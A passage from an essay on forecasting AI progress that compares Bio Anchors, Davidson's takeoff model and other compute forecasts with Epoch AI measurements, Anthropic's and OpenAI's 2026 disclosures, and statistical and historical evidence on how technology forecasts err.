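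Epoch AI points out that the result of such an experiment depends heavily on the benchmark and the score that counts as a match. Matching AlexNet had become easy by 2019, and researchers had already found most of the easy improvements. Astral Codex Ten argues that harder tasks leave more room for progress, which would explain why algorithms at the frontier improved faster.

### Davidson's model and the Crox scorecard

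In 2023 Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, added feedback to Cotra's framework. In his model, as AI automates more work, it attracts more investment and does some of the research on better chips and algorithms. According to Open Philanthropy's summary of his report, going from an AI that could readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks to one that could perform all of them would take about 10,000 times as much effective compute. The model's median prediction was that this transition would take three years.

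Davidson's model predicted that AI that could do everything would arrive in the early 2040s. In 2025 John Crox compared the model's assumptions with measurements and projections from Epoch AI. Alexander discusses the results and applies most of them to Cotra's forecast as well. The table gives the annual growth factors.

| | Cotra and Davidson | Epoch AI's data |
|---|---|---|
| Real compute (spending, price and run length) | about 2.8, implied by the other rows | 3.6 |
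| Algorithmic progress | about 1.3 | 3.0 |
| Effective compute | 3.6 | 10.7 |

The number 3.6 appears twice by coincidence. The forecasters expected *effective* compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, while *real* compute alone grew that fast.

About three-quarters of the error, on a logarithmic scale, came from algorithms. The forecasts of spending and price were close, which was impressive in 2020, before the data-centre boom. Neither forecaster included run length. Epoch AI found that training runs had been getting about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020, so leaving out run length could explain the rest of the error. Forecasting 3.6-fold annual growth in effective compute instead of 10.7-fold makes the forecast too low by a factor of more than 200 after five years.

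Crox attributed growth of 35 to 60% a year to price-performance, which is between an eighth and a fifth of the total growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale. So even a perfectly accurate successor to the ITRS would cover only a small part of what drives a modern AI forecast.

Astral Codex Ten says that Davidson's model gives 2030 with Epoch AI's numbers, and that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought Cotra's forecast very close. In Crox's own calculation, however, faster growth moved the date only from 2040 to late 2034. Crox reached 2028 in the central case, and 2030 on average across scenarios, by also assuming that the AI systems of 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. This assumption lowered the requirement for full automation from 10³⁶ effective operations to 2 × 10³². Crox admitted that the 2.5% was hard to base on evidence.

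Crox also gives the original model's growth in effective compute as 2.5-fold a year rather than 3.6-fold, so the error may have been larger than Alexander's table suggests. With either figure, an error about algorithms alone can't explain a miss this large. The forecasters probably also overestimated the compute needed for advanced AI, although nobody can confirm that until such an AI exists.

Cotra's forecast was also too narrow. Her model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now consider most likely. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, had criticised the model for treating quantities such as algorithmic efficiency as single values instead of ranges that could change over time.

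### AI 2027 and the projection to 2030

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, is a scenario in which AI research becomes automated within about two years. In its compute forecast, the world's stock of AI computing power grows 2.25-fold a year, or about tenfold between March 2025 and December 2027. So far the forecast looks accurate, though perhaps slightly low. Josh You estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If sales keep growing at a steady rate, the total stock eventually grows at the same rate.

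The scenario was less accurate about individual models. Its fictional leading company trains a model with 10²⁷ operations by late 2025 and is building data centres for a run of 10²⁸. Grok 4 used an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ operations, about half as many as the fictional 2025 model. The scenario, which was more bullish about AI progress than almost any other forecast, overestimated training compute by at least a factor of two.

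In a 2024 study of whether scaling can continue until 2030, Epoch AI projected that the largest training run by then would use about 2 × 10²⁹ operations, 10,000 times as many as GPT-4's. This would continue the existing growth of about fourfold a year. Epoch AI considered possible bottlenecks one at a time. For each, it conservatively estimated the supply in 2030 and calculated the largest run that supply would allow, assuming the run lasted two to nine months.

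| Bottleneck | Estimated supply in 2030 | Largest run |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1–5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several US sites | 2–45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20–400 million, in H100 equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |

This method is better than simply extending a trend line because it involves working out what would have to exist for the trend to continue. Its forecast was also accurate at first. Fourfold annual growth from GPT-4 gives 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in July 2025, which matches the estimate for Grok 4. By late 2026 the same growth gives about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Companies keep the size of their largest training runs secret, so it isn't clear whether any of them has reached that level, but Anthropic's December 2026 disclosure suggests that Anthropic has not.

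### What Anthropic disclosed

On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, in response to a similar disclosure by OpenAI. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan wrote that Anthropic had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that set new performance records.

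Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said outsiders had generally overestimated the company's training compute. 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that he attributes many recent gains to better algorithms as well as more compute. He also believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, so its figures may not be typical.

The word "most" leaves room for exceptions. In a discussion under *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the size of AI models from hardware and prices, points out that Anthropic's largest models may well have used more than 10²⁶ operations. He had put the initial training of an earlier model family, Claude Opus 4, at 3 × 10²⁶ operations in 8-bit arithmetic, but now guesses that it needed about half as many chips as he had thought. He also guesses that Anthropic's next and larger model might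 take about 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations. These guesses show how imprecisely outsiders could estimate training compute, even for a well-studied company.

If outside estimates of other companies' training compute are also too high, the measured growth rates need correcting. For example, if recent models used a third of the estimated compute and the error built up over five years, compute grew 2.9-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. The correction doesn't change how capable the models are, so algorithms must have improved 3.7-fold a year instead of 3.0-fold. A forecaster could therefore be right about AI progress but wrong about the growth of both compute and algorithms, its main causes.

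The same problem affects predictions of how many models will pass a fixed threshold, which matters for laws that apply only above a certain amount of compute. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) predicted that 14 to 16 models in a typical year would be within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far (90% range: 6 to 35). It said that its database might not be representative. Anthropic now recommends that regulators use a threshold of 10²⁵ instead of 10²⁶.

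### How fast do algorithms improve?

Several groups have tried to measure the factor that Cotra underestimated. Anson Ho and colleagues collected results from language models released between 2012 and 2023 and fitted a formula for a model's loss, its average error in predicting the next piece of text:

$$L = E_0 + \frac{a}{N_{\text{eff}}^{\alpha}} + \frac{b}{D_{\text{eff}}^{\beta}}$$

$E_0$ is the error that no model can remove, and the other terms shrink as the model gets more parameters, $N$, or more training data, $D$. Effective parameters and effective data each equal the actual amount multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially over time, and the growth rate measures algorithmic progress. By this estimate, the compute needed to reach a given loss fell about threefold a year.

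*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists this estimate with two others: a guess of fourfold a year by Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and a threefold estimate based on the falling price of using open models. The three seemed to agree, but two papers from December 2025 gave higher estimates. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by Ho and colleagues, combined many AI tests into one scale of ability and estimated about sixfold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimated 16- to 60-fold.

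| Estimate | Growth in efficiency per year |
|---|---|
| Cotra's assumption, 2020 | 1.3× |
| Hernandez and Brown, 2020 | 1.7× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6× |
| MIRI, 2025 | 16–60× |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Ho's first study covered only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. MIRI's study covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to reason and follow instructions. MIRI also measures catch-up progress, which is how much less compute a later developer needs to match an earlier frontier model. Matching a model's performance is easier than reaching it first, partly because the later developer can learn from the earlier model's answers.

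Forecasters can't safely replace Cotra's 1.3 with any of these figures without considering which kind of progress their forecast depends on. Even the difference between 3 and 6, which is small compared with the range in the table, compounds to a factor of 32 over five years.

The identity also treats training compute and algorithmic progress as separate factors, but some algorithms help only large models. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which one technique improves efficiency 1.1-fold in a run of 10²⁰ operations and fourfold in a run of 10²⁵. If training runs stopped growing, some of what now counts as algorithmic progress would stop too. Davidson thinks this matters less if companies measure progress every few months at the scale they are then using, as he guesses they do.

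### The jump in pretraining loss

In late 2024, headlines announced that scaling was dead. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes reports that companies were gaining too little from larger pretraining runs, which the disappointing GPT-4.5 seemed to confirm in February 2025. Data OpenAI has since released suggest the reports were right about its pretraining at the time but wrong about what would follow.

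In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the loss of OpenAI's base models since GPT-3.5. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from post-training. After GPT-5.2, the loss began to fall quickly.

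Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures, leaving out OpenAI's internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

Under the usual scaling laws, the part of the loss that training can remove is a power of effective compute, so each further reduction of the same size takes a larger multiple of compute than the last. If effective compute grows at a steady exponential rate, loss should fall more and more slowly. For loss to fall seven times as fast as before, that growth rate has to rise at least sevenfold. A developer whose effective pretraining compute had been doubling every year would now need to multiply it by more than 100 a year.

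No one could keep up that pace for long, which is a reason to suspect a one-time gain. *gw's Shortform* (2026) proposes that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem around March 2026, and then applied two years of research at once. On this view, forecasters should average over the whole period. A total improvement of roughly 0.18 over four years is about 0.046 a year, which is twice the earlier rate rather than seven times it. The average seems safer to extrapolate until there are more data.

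There are also doubts about the measurement. OpenAI tested its models on a small sample of its own code, and the researcher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts that, but mentions a concern that the data may not correct for a change in how OpenAI's models split text into tokens. Radar Digital reports that METR put the acceleration at four- to tenfold, and that tests of the finished models showed nothing comparable.

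AI models can also improve without any improvement in pretraining loss. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had nearly identical pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of abilities. GPT-4.5 had a better loss than OpenAI's reasoning model o3, but it scored 137 and o3 scored 149. A forecaster who followed only loss would have seen a plateau from 2023 to 2025, when AI was improving fast. Similarly, a forecaster who followed clock speed in 2010 would have missed the gains from GPUs.

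### What the forecasts to 2030 assume

Electricity is the limit most like the one that stopped clock speeds from rising. A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations lasting six months needs about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP/s. If each Nvidia Rubin chip reaches 40% of its peak speed and uses 3 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, the run takes about 8 million chips and 24 gigawatts in 16-bit arithmetic, far beyond any planned site. In 4-bit arithmetic, it takes about 900,000 chips and 2.7 gigawatts. Whether power is a serious obstacle therefore depends largely on whether developers can train in very low precision, and little room remains to reduce precision further.

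TSMC makes most advanced AI chips, and three companies make almost all high-bandwidth memory, which takes roughly three times as much silicon per bit as ordinary DRAM. If the world's AI computing power grows 2.5-fold a year and the largest training run grows fourfold, that run's share of the total has to grow 1.6-fold a year, or more than sixfold over four years. Developers also need chips to serve their customers. Sevilla (2026) estimates in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens, the pieces of text that models process and produce, is growing much faster than the capacity to supply them.

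A company can build a data centre in a year or two, sometimes much less, but a chip factory takes two to four years, and new power lines often take longer. Much of the computing supply for 2030 therefore depends on decisions made by about 2027. The near future is easier to forecast than clock speeds were, because outsiders can count the factories and power plants under construction. These construction times also mean that a sudden rise in demand can't increase supply right away.

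**Run length** has an approximate limit that comes from progress itself. A company usually fixes its chips and methods when a run begins, so a longer run must start earlier, with worse ones. If chips and algorithms together improve at a continuous rate $g$, a run that must end by a certain date gets the most effective compute when its length $T$ maximises

$$T e^{-gT}$$

and that happens at $T = 1/g$. With price-performance growing 1.4-fold a year and algorithms threefold, $g$ is about 1.4 and the best length is a little over eight months. Epoch AI puts the limit at about nine months and expects frontier runs to reach it around 2027. Longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, so losing this factor would matter.

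The assumption that funding will continue is the one most likely to fail the way the power-density assumption did. The ITRS discussed the power limit but left it out of its clock-speed formula. Similarly, Epoch AI's study calculates how much scaling the supply of power and chips would allow. Epoch AI notes that scaling to 2030 also depends on whether developers will invest hundreds of billions of dollars, but leaves a thorough analysis of that decision outside the study's scope.

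Growth in spending on AI compute must slow well before 2030, even if AI is extremely profitable. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, finds that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute between July and September 2026, a rate of about $40 billion a year, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending has been growing threefold a year. Four more years of fourfold growth would bring Anthropic's spending to about $10 trillion a year, roughly a third of US GDP.

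### Will growth slow down?

The case for a slowdown is that two of the three sources of real compute growth are temporary. When runs stop getting longer, growth drops from 3.6-fold a year to about 2.6-fold. If spending also levels off, only improving price-performance is left, and growth falls to perhaps 1.4-fold. With algorithmic progress still at threefold a year, effective compute would then grow about 4.2-fold a year, close to what Cotra and Davidson originally expected, instead of 10.7-fold.

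Algorithmic progress might slow as well, because researchers need computers to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the pace of software progress is proportional to

$$(\text{research labour})^{0.55} \times (\text{research compute})^{0.45}$$

A company that quadruples its research compute with the same labour speeds up its software progress by a factor of about 1.9. Most of that yearly boost ends when spending stops growing. The exponents behind this estimate are one researcher's assumption, but any model in which experiments matter also implies a slowdown.

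The main reply is that recent progress has depended less on huge training runs than the forecasts assumed. Anthropic reached the frontier with runs below 10²⁶ operations. McCandlish expects progress to accelerate further as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if runs do not get much larger. In Tadepalli's formula, AI that does research counts as labour, so it could make up for some of the missing compute. However, with an exponent below one, each doubling of labour less than doubles the speed.

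Companies can also use more of the computers they already pay for on their largest training runs. At $2 to $3 an hour for an H100 running at 40% of its peak, a run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $140 million to $210 million, or around half a percent of what Anthropic now spends on compute in a year. If that spending froze, Anthropic could still increase its largest run 3.6-fold a year for almost three years before the run took up a fifth of the budget. It would have to take the chips from paying customers or smaller experiments, which would be expensive while demand for tokens exceeds supply. But the size of training runs would not immediately reflect a freeze in spending, so a forecaster who watched only the largest runs could miss the start of a slowdown by a year or more.

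## How much a hardware error moves an AI date

An error in a hardware forecast shifts an AI date by an amount that depends on how fast the forecast quantity is growing. If a forecast is too high by a factor $R$, and the quantity grows by a factor $G$ each year, the world reaches the forecast level late by

$$\frac{\ln R}{\ln G}$$

years. The table shows the delay from a tenfold shortfall at three growth rates, all from the comparison of Bio Anchors with later measurements.

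| What AI ability depends on | Growth per year | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Price-performance alone | 1.4× | 6.8 years |
| Training compute | 3.6× | 1.8 years |
| Effective compute | 10.7× | 1.0 year |

Moravec and Kurzweil used the assumptions in the first row, and most current forecasters use those in the third. Kurzweil's formula was about 220 times too high for 2026, even counting 4-bit arithmetic. That error delays the predicted date of AI by 16 years if AI requires a sufficiently powerful $1,000 computer, but by only 2.3 years if developers can also spend more and improve their algorithms at recent rates.

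The clock-speed forecast shows how the formula can mislead. The 2001 roadmap's figure for 2016 was 5.8 times the best short-burst speed and about seven times the 4 GHz that Intel's fastest desktop chip could sustain. A sevenfold error takes ten years to make up at the roadmap's average growth rate of 21% a year, fifty years at the 4% that Kahng expected in 2013, and nearly a century at the 2% that actually followed. The delay depends on the growth rate after the miss, and a large miss is often a sign that growth has slowed. The same caution applies to the table's last row. If spending and run length stopped growing, effective compute would grow about 4.2-fold a year, and a tenfold shortfall would cause a delay of 1.6 years instead of one.

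### If chips stopped improving

If price-performance stopped improving tomorrow and everything else continued, growth in effective compute would fall from 10.7-fold a year to about 7.6-fold, so any given gain would take 17% longer. An AI date ten years away would move back by less than two years, but a forecast based on price-performance alone, like Moravec's, would never come true.

That calculation treats algorithms as independent of chips, which may be badly wrong. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, make the opposite assumption. They forecast the time horizon, a measure from the evaluator METR: the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI agent completes with a given reliability. Their model has two equations:

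$$Y = F(AC), \qquad \frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

$Y$ is the time horizon, $C$ is training compute, $A$ is the multiplier from better algorithms and $E$ is the compute researchers use for experiments. $\beta$ measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find, and $\lambda$ measures how much extra experiments help. In the long run, $A$ grows at $\lambda/\beta$ times the growth rate of $E$. If training and experiment compute both grow half as fast, algorithms improve and the time horizon grows half as fast too.

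If the growth rate of training compute halves, from 3.6-fold a year to about 1.9-fold, and algorithms still improve threefold a year, a given gain in effective compute takes 36% longer. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, the same slowdown makes it take twice as long.

In OpenAI's own spending projections, compute growth slows from about 2028. With those projections, the model gives 2033 as the date when AI can do month-long tasks with 50% reliability, while the simple trend gives 2029. At 80% reliability, the same milestone is delayed by seven years. Distant milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them falls in the slow period.

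The evidence for the model is limited. The researchers compared several sizes of two language model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, in which training methods were nearly constant. On logarithmic axes, time horizon rose roughly linearly with compute, with some levelling off at the high end. This supports the first equation but doesn't test the second, which produces most of the extra delay.

The second equation also leaves out research labour, so it doesn't allow for AI systems speeding up algorithms while compute stands still. An appendix adds labour, and the delay shrinks if labour keeps growing when compute growth slows. Now that AI agents do a growing share of the leading labs' research, a seven-year delay looks more like a pessimistic case than a central one.

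The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 is some evidence for both sides. Epoch AI reports that the model's final training run took 2.8 million GPU hours on restricted chips, compared with 30.8 million on faster chips for the largest Llama 3.1. Better algorithms made up for much of the missing hardware. But the most valuable of them worked best at large scale, so a company with very little compute might never have discovered them.

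### How fast forecast errors grow

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested trend extrapolation on 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, using 10 to 39 years of cost and production data for each. It used hindcasting, which means fitting a rule only to data from before a past date and then checking the rule's forecasts against what happened next.

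The researchers compared six rules for forecasting technology costs. Under a generalised Moore's law, cost falls by a constant percentage each year. Under Wright's law, from a 1936 study of aircraft, it falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Wright's law did best, and Moore's was close behind because production usually grows exponentially too, in which case the two rules give the same prediction. A rule combining both fitted past data well but forecast so badly that the researchers dropped it from the main comparison.

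The square root of the logarithmic error grew by about 0.025 for each additional year of forecast horizon. For example, a forecast for solar electricity based on data up to 2009 gave an expected cost of 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, give or take a factor of two, and 2 cents in 2030, give or take a factor of about five.

The choice between the two laws could matter for AI chips, because manufacturers have increased production so quickly. Wright's law would therefore predict that costs fall faster, while Moore's law would predict no change in the rate. Using both is only a weak check, because their errors usually have the same direction and a similar size, according to *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017).

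Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, went further and derived a formula for the error. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift: each year it moves by its average amount plus a random shock, and later years don't undo the shock. Shocks also tend to carry over partly into the next year. For a forecast $\tau$ years ahead, based on $m$ yearly changes, the standard deviation of the error in the logarithm is

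$$K\sqrt{\frac{\left((1+\theta)^2-\frac{2\theta}{m}\right)B-2\theta}{1+\theta^2}}, \qquad B=\tau+\frac{\tau^2}{m}$$

$K$ is the typical size of a yearly deviation from the trend, and $\theta$ measures how much of a shock carries over. In $B$, the term $\tau$ comes from the accumulation of new shocks, and $\tau^2/m$ comes from estimating the trend from too few years of data. With nine years of data, the second term is larger than the first for forecasts more than nine years ahead.

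The test covered 53 improving technologies and about 6,400 forecasts of up to 20 years. With $\theta$ set to 0.63, the predicted errors matched the real ones well at almost every horizon. A model without carry-over predicted squared errors only about half as large as the real ones. Beyond 11 years, progress tended to be a little slower than forecast, but few of the data series were long enough to show this.

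Farmer and Lafond also found that fast-improving technologies are less predictable. On average, $K$ was 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly logarithmic rate of improvement.

### An interval for 2030 and 2035

This lets us put a range on the price-performance of AI chips. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's GB300, from 2025, is about 37 times as cost-effective as the P100, from 2016. Price-performance therefore grew 49% a year for nine years, or 0.40 a year in natural logarithms, which implies a $K$ of about 0.32. With $m = 9$ and $\theta = 0.63$, the formula gives the following 80% intervals, with performance per dollar in 2025 set to 1.

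| | 2030 | 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Central forecast | 7.4 | 55 |
| 80% interval | 1.6 to 34 | 4.4 to 700 |
| Error in years, if only price-performance matters | ±3.8 | ±6.3 |
| Error in years, at 10.7-fold growth | ±0.6 | ±1.1 |

The hardware intervals are very wide, but the values in the last row are small. Someone forecasting AI for 2035 could be wrong about chip prices by a factor of 12 and still miss the date by only about a year, provided the other inputs kept growing.

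The calculation is rough because it measures the trend from only two chips and takes $K$ from other technologies. With the lower $K$ of 0.24 that Farmer and Lafond measured for transistors, the interval for 2035 narrows to between 8 and 360.

Uncertainty about how much compute AI needs is far larger than the error in hardware forecasts. Cotra's lifetime and evolution anchors differ by a factor of about 10¹⁶. Even if compute grew 10.7-fold a year, it would take more than 15 years to grow by that much.

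### Growth rates as ranges

A timeline model that uses a single value for each growth rate leaves out most of this uncertainty. In 2022 Marius Hobbhahn reran Cotra's model with different numbers in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, and the median date for transformative AI moved from about 2052 to 2036. Hobbhahn thought the new version was still overconfident because it treated the pace of chip prices and algorithms as "static singular values rather than distributions that change over time". He therefore made his personal forecast wider than the model's, with a median of 2041.

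Hobbhahn's changes also show which inputs matter. He expected the compute needed for a given result to halve every 1.3 to 1.6 years, while Cotra had assumed 2 to 3.5. Taking the middle of each range, that difference grows to a factor of about 24 over 14 years. He also expected hardware to improve more slowly, doubling every 2.8 years instead of 2.5, a difference that grows to a factor of only 1.5 over the same period. By December 2023, when his median was 2030 or earlier, he thought the hardware change had probably been a mistake because it relied on 32-bit arithmetic. The change had moved his date by less than a year.

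Astral Codex Ten argues that ranges would have allowed a formal sensitivity analysis, in which a forecaster varies each input across its plausible range and records how far the date moves. This might have shown how much the date depended on algorithmic progress. Cotra did something similar, but only informally, by discussing which inputs mattered and letting readers change them.

A range of growth rates that is symmetric on a logarithmic scale gives a range of AI dates with a longer tail on the late side. Suppose AI needs 10,000 times today's effective compute. At 10.7-fold growth a year, that takes 3.9 years. Now suppose growth is equally likely to be 4-fold or 29-fold a year, which are about equally far from 10.7-fold on a logarithmic scale. The slower rate moves the date 2.8 years later, while the faster rate moves it only 1.1 years earlier.

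A simulation also understates uncertainty if it draws a new growth rate independently for each year, because high and low years cancel out, but an error in the estimated average rate pushes the forecast in the same direction every year. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% range of four to six. Sustained growth at the top of that range would produce 7.6 times as much compute as growth at the bottom after five years, and 58 times as much after ten.

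Rates also change. The growth of new AI computing capacity has slowed since a surge in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Inputs also move together, since a fall in investment would reduce spending, experiments and probably run length. Astral Codex Ten notes that several smaller errors in Bio Anchors went in the same direction as the large one. A model that draws each input separately would give that pattern a very low probability.

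### Extend the trend or model the mechanism?

Forecasters disagree about whether to trust trends at all. In *Model Combination and Adjustment*, Muehlhauser describes two approaches. Forecasters who take an outside view ignore the details and assume that something will behave as similar things have in the past. Those who take an inside view work out its behavior from its causes.

The economist Robin Hanson prefers outside views for distant or unfamiliar questions, because new theories are far too easy to invent and hard to check. Yudkowsky replies that when the causes are new, people just argue about which past cases count as similar. He recommends a "weak inside view", which means thinking through the causes but drawing only loose conclusions.

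Clock speed is a good test because both approaches were available in 2001. The first two rows of the table extrapolate Intel's clock speeds to 2016, one from 740 kHz in 1971 (its first microprocessor) and the other from 25 MHz in 1989. The last row uses the roadmap's model but replaces the 0.4 volts it expected for desktop chips with the 0.9 volts it expected for phone chips, holding switching power constant.

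| Method | Forecast for 2016 (GHz) | Ratio error |
|---|---|---|
| Trend from 1971 to 2000 | 100 | 20 |
| Trend from 1989 to 2000 | 580 | 116 |
| The roadmap's gate-delay model | 28.8 | 5.8 |
| The same model at phone-chip voltage | 5.7 | 1.1 |

The inside views did better. Even the roadmap's flawed model was much closer than either trend, because it accounted for pipelining running out. The true figure, 5.0 GHz, falls below the long trend's 95% interval, which is 5.5 to about 1,800 GHz by Farmer and Lafond's formula. The shorter trend's interval includes the true figure, but at 4 to 85,000 GHz it is too wide to be useful for planning.

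The last row is less impressive than it looks because, although every number in it was in print in 2001, it depends on a guess that desktop chips would face the same voltage limit as phones. Many other adjustments would have seemed just as reasonable. Yudkowsky's weak inside view would have supported only the conclusion that power was becoming a serious limit. Borkar and Gelsinger had both reached that conclusion without predicting a stall.

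Forecasters also had no single obvious outside view. They could have expected more growth, because the chip industry had escaped earlier power problems by changing its type of transistor, or a plateau, because airliner speeds rose for decades and then levelled off around 1960.

Muehlhauser proposes combining several outside views, weighted by relevance, and then adjusting the result with an inside view where the causes are well understood. The geometric mean of the four forecasts above is 55 GHz, which is still eleven times too high. Keeping the forecasts as separate possibilities works better. A forecaster who gave a 25% chance to a stall near 5 GHz, and the rest to continued growth, would still have had a median far above the truth. But that forecaster would have been prepared for the stall, and anyone using the forecast to estimate when AI would arrive could have worked out what a stall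 would mean.

One reader of the essay objected that choosing which outside views to combine is itself an inside view. Another suggested choosing them before looking at the question, which seems a sensible precaution, although the choice still requires judgement.

Training compute has the same problem today. The largest known run used 5 × 10²⁶ operations in 2025, and extending fivefold annual growth from there gives 1.6 × 10³⁰ in 2030. The error formula puts the 80% interval at roughly 3 × 10²⁷ to 10³³. A run at the top of that range would probably cost more than $10 trillion, so the upper bound is almost useless to a forecaster. Epoch AI's inside-view estimate, from a study of power and chip supply, was about 2 × 10²⁹. It seems reasonable here to start from the trend and use the physical and financial limits to cut off the top of the range.

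### Objections to learning from the roadmaps

**There are too few independent cases.** The errors in clock speed, voltage and gate length all came from one industry and largely from one spreadsheet, so they are closer to one failure than three. The statistical studies help because they cover dozens of unrelated products and find that errors grow in a similar way.

However, only four of the 53 technologies in Farmer and Lafond's test are computer hardware, and most are industrial chemicals. Farmer and Lafond also dropped 13 technologies whose costs hadn't clearly fallen over the whole period, including nuclear power, whose costs had risen. A forecaster at the time couldn't have known which ones to drop, so real forecasts of progress probably do somewhat worse than the test suggests.

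**The result depends on which forecasts we grade.** The clock speed forecast is famous because it was so wrong. A report that graded only half-pitch forecasts would have concluded that roadmaps are excellent. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* finds that the breakthrough technologies MIT's *Technology Review* picked did poorly, and suggests watching components that have already improved quickly for decades, such as integrated circuits. That fits the contrast between half-pitch and molecular memory.

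The best protection against cherry-picking is to choose a document in advance and grade every row. Graded this way, the 2001 roadmap has some very good forecasts and some terrible ones, and its readers had no simple way to tell which were which.

**The roadmaps were targets.** This excuses some of the people who wrote them, but it doesn't help anyone who used the numbers to predict AI. More recently, Whitfill and colleagues also relied on targets when they used OpenAI's spending projections. These are the company's own plans, and a company raising money has reasons to make them ambitious. If OpenAI spends less than it planned, the delays will be longer than those in the paper.

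**Today's growth comes mostly from spending and software.** This is the most serious objection, because clock speed ran into a physical limit, but physics doesn't stop companies from buying more chips. A stall in chip technology would now move the date in an AI forecast much less than it would have moved Moravec's.

But spending may reach its limits sooner. Epoch AI finds that the leading labs probably use less than half of the world's AI compute, so for a few years they can grow faster than the total supply by taking a larger share. A lab that starts with a tenth of the supply and increases its compute fourfold a year, while the supply grows 2.5-fold, would need all of it in about five years. After that, it could grow only as fast as chip makers and builders expand. Capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

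Software progress is harder to compare with anything in the roadmaps. Algorithms have no known limit like the one threshold voltage set for chips, and AI systems that do research could improve algorithms faster. The roadmaps' record is therefore weak evidence about whether software progress will continue, though it is a better guide to the hardware and construction that the research still depends on.
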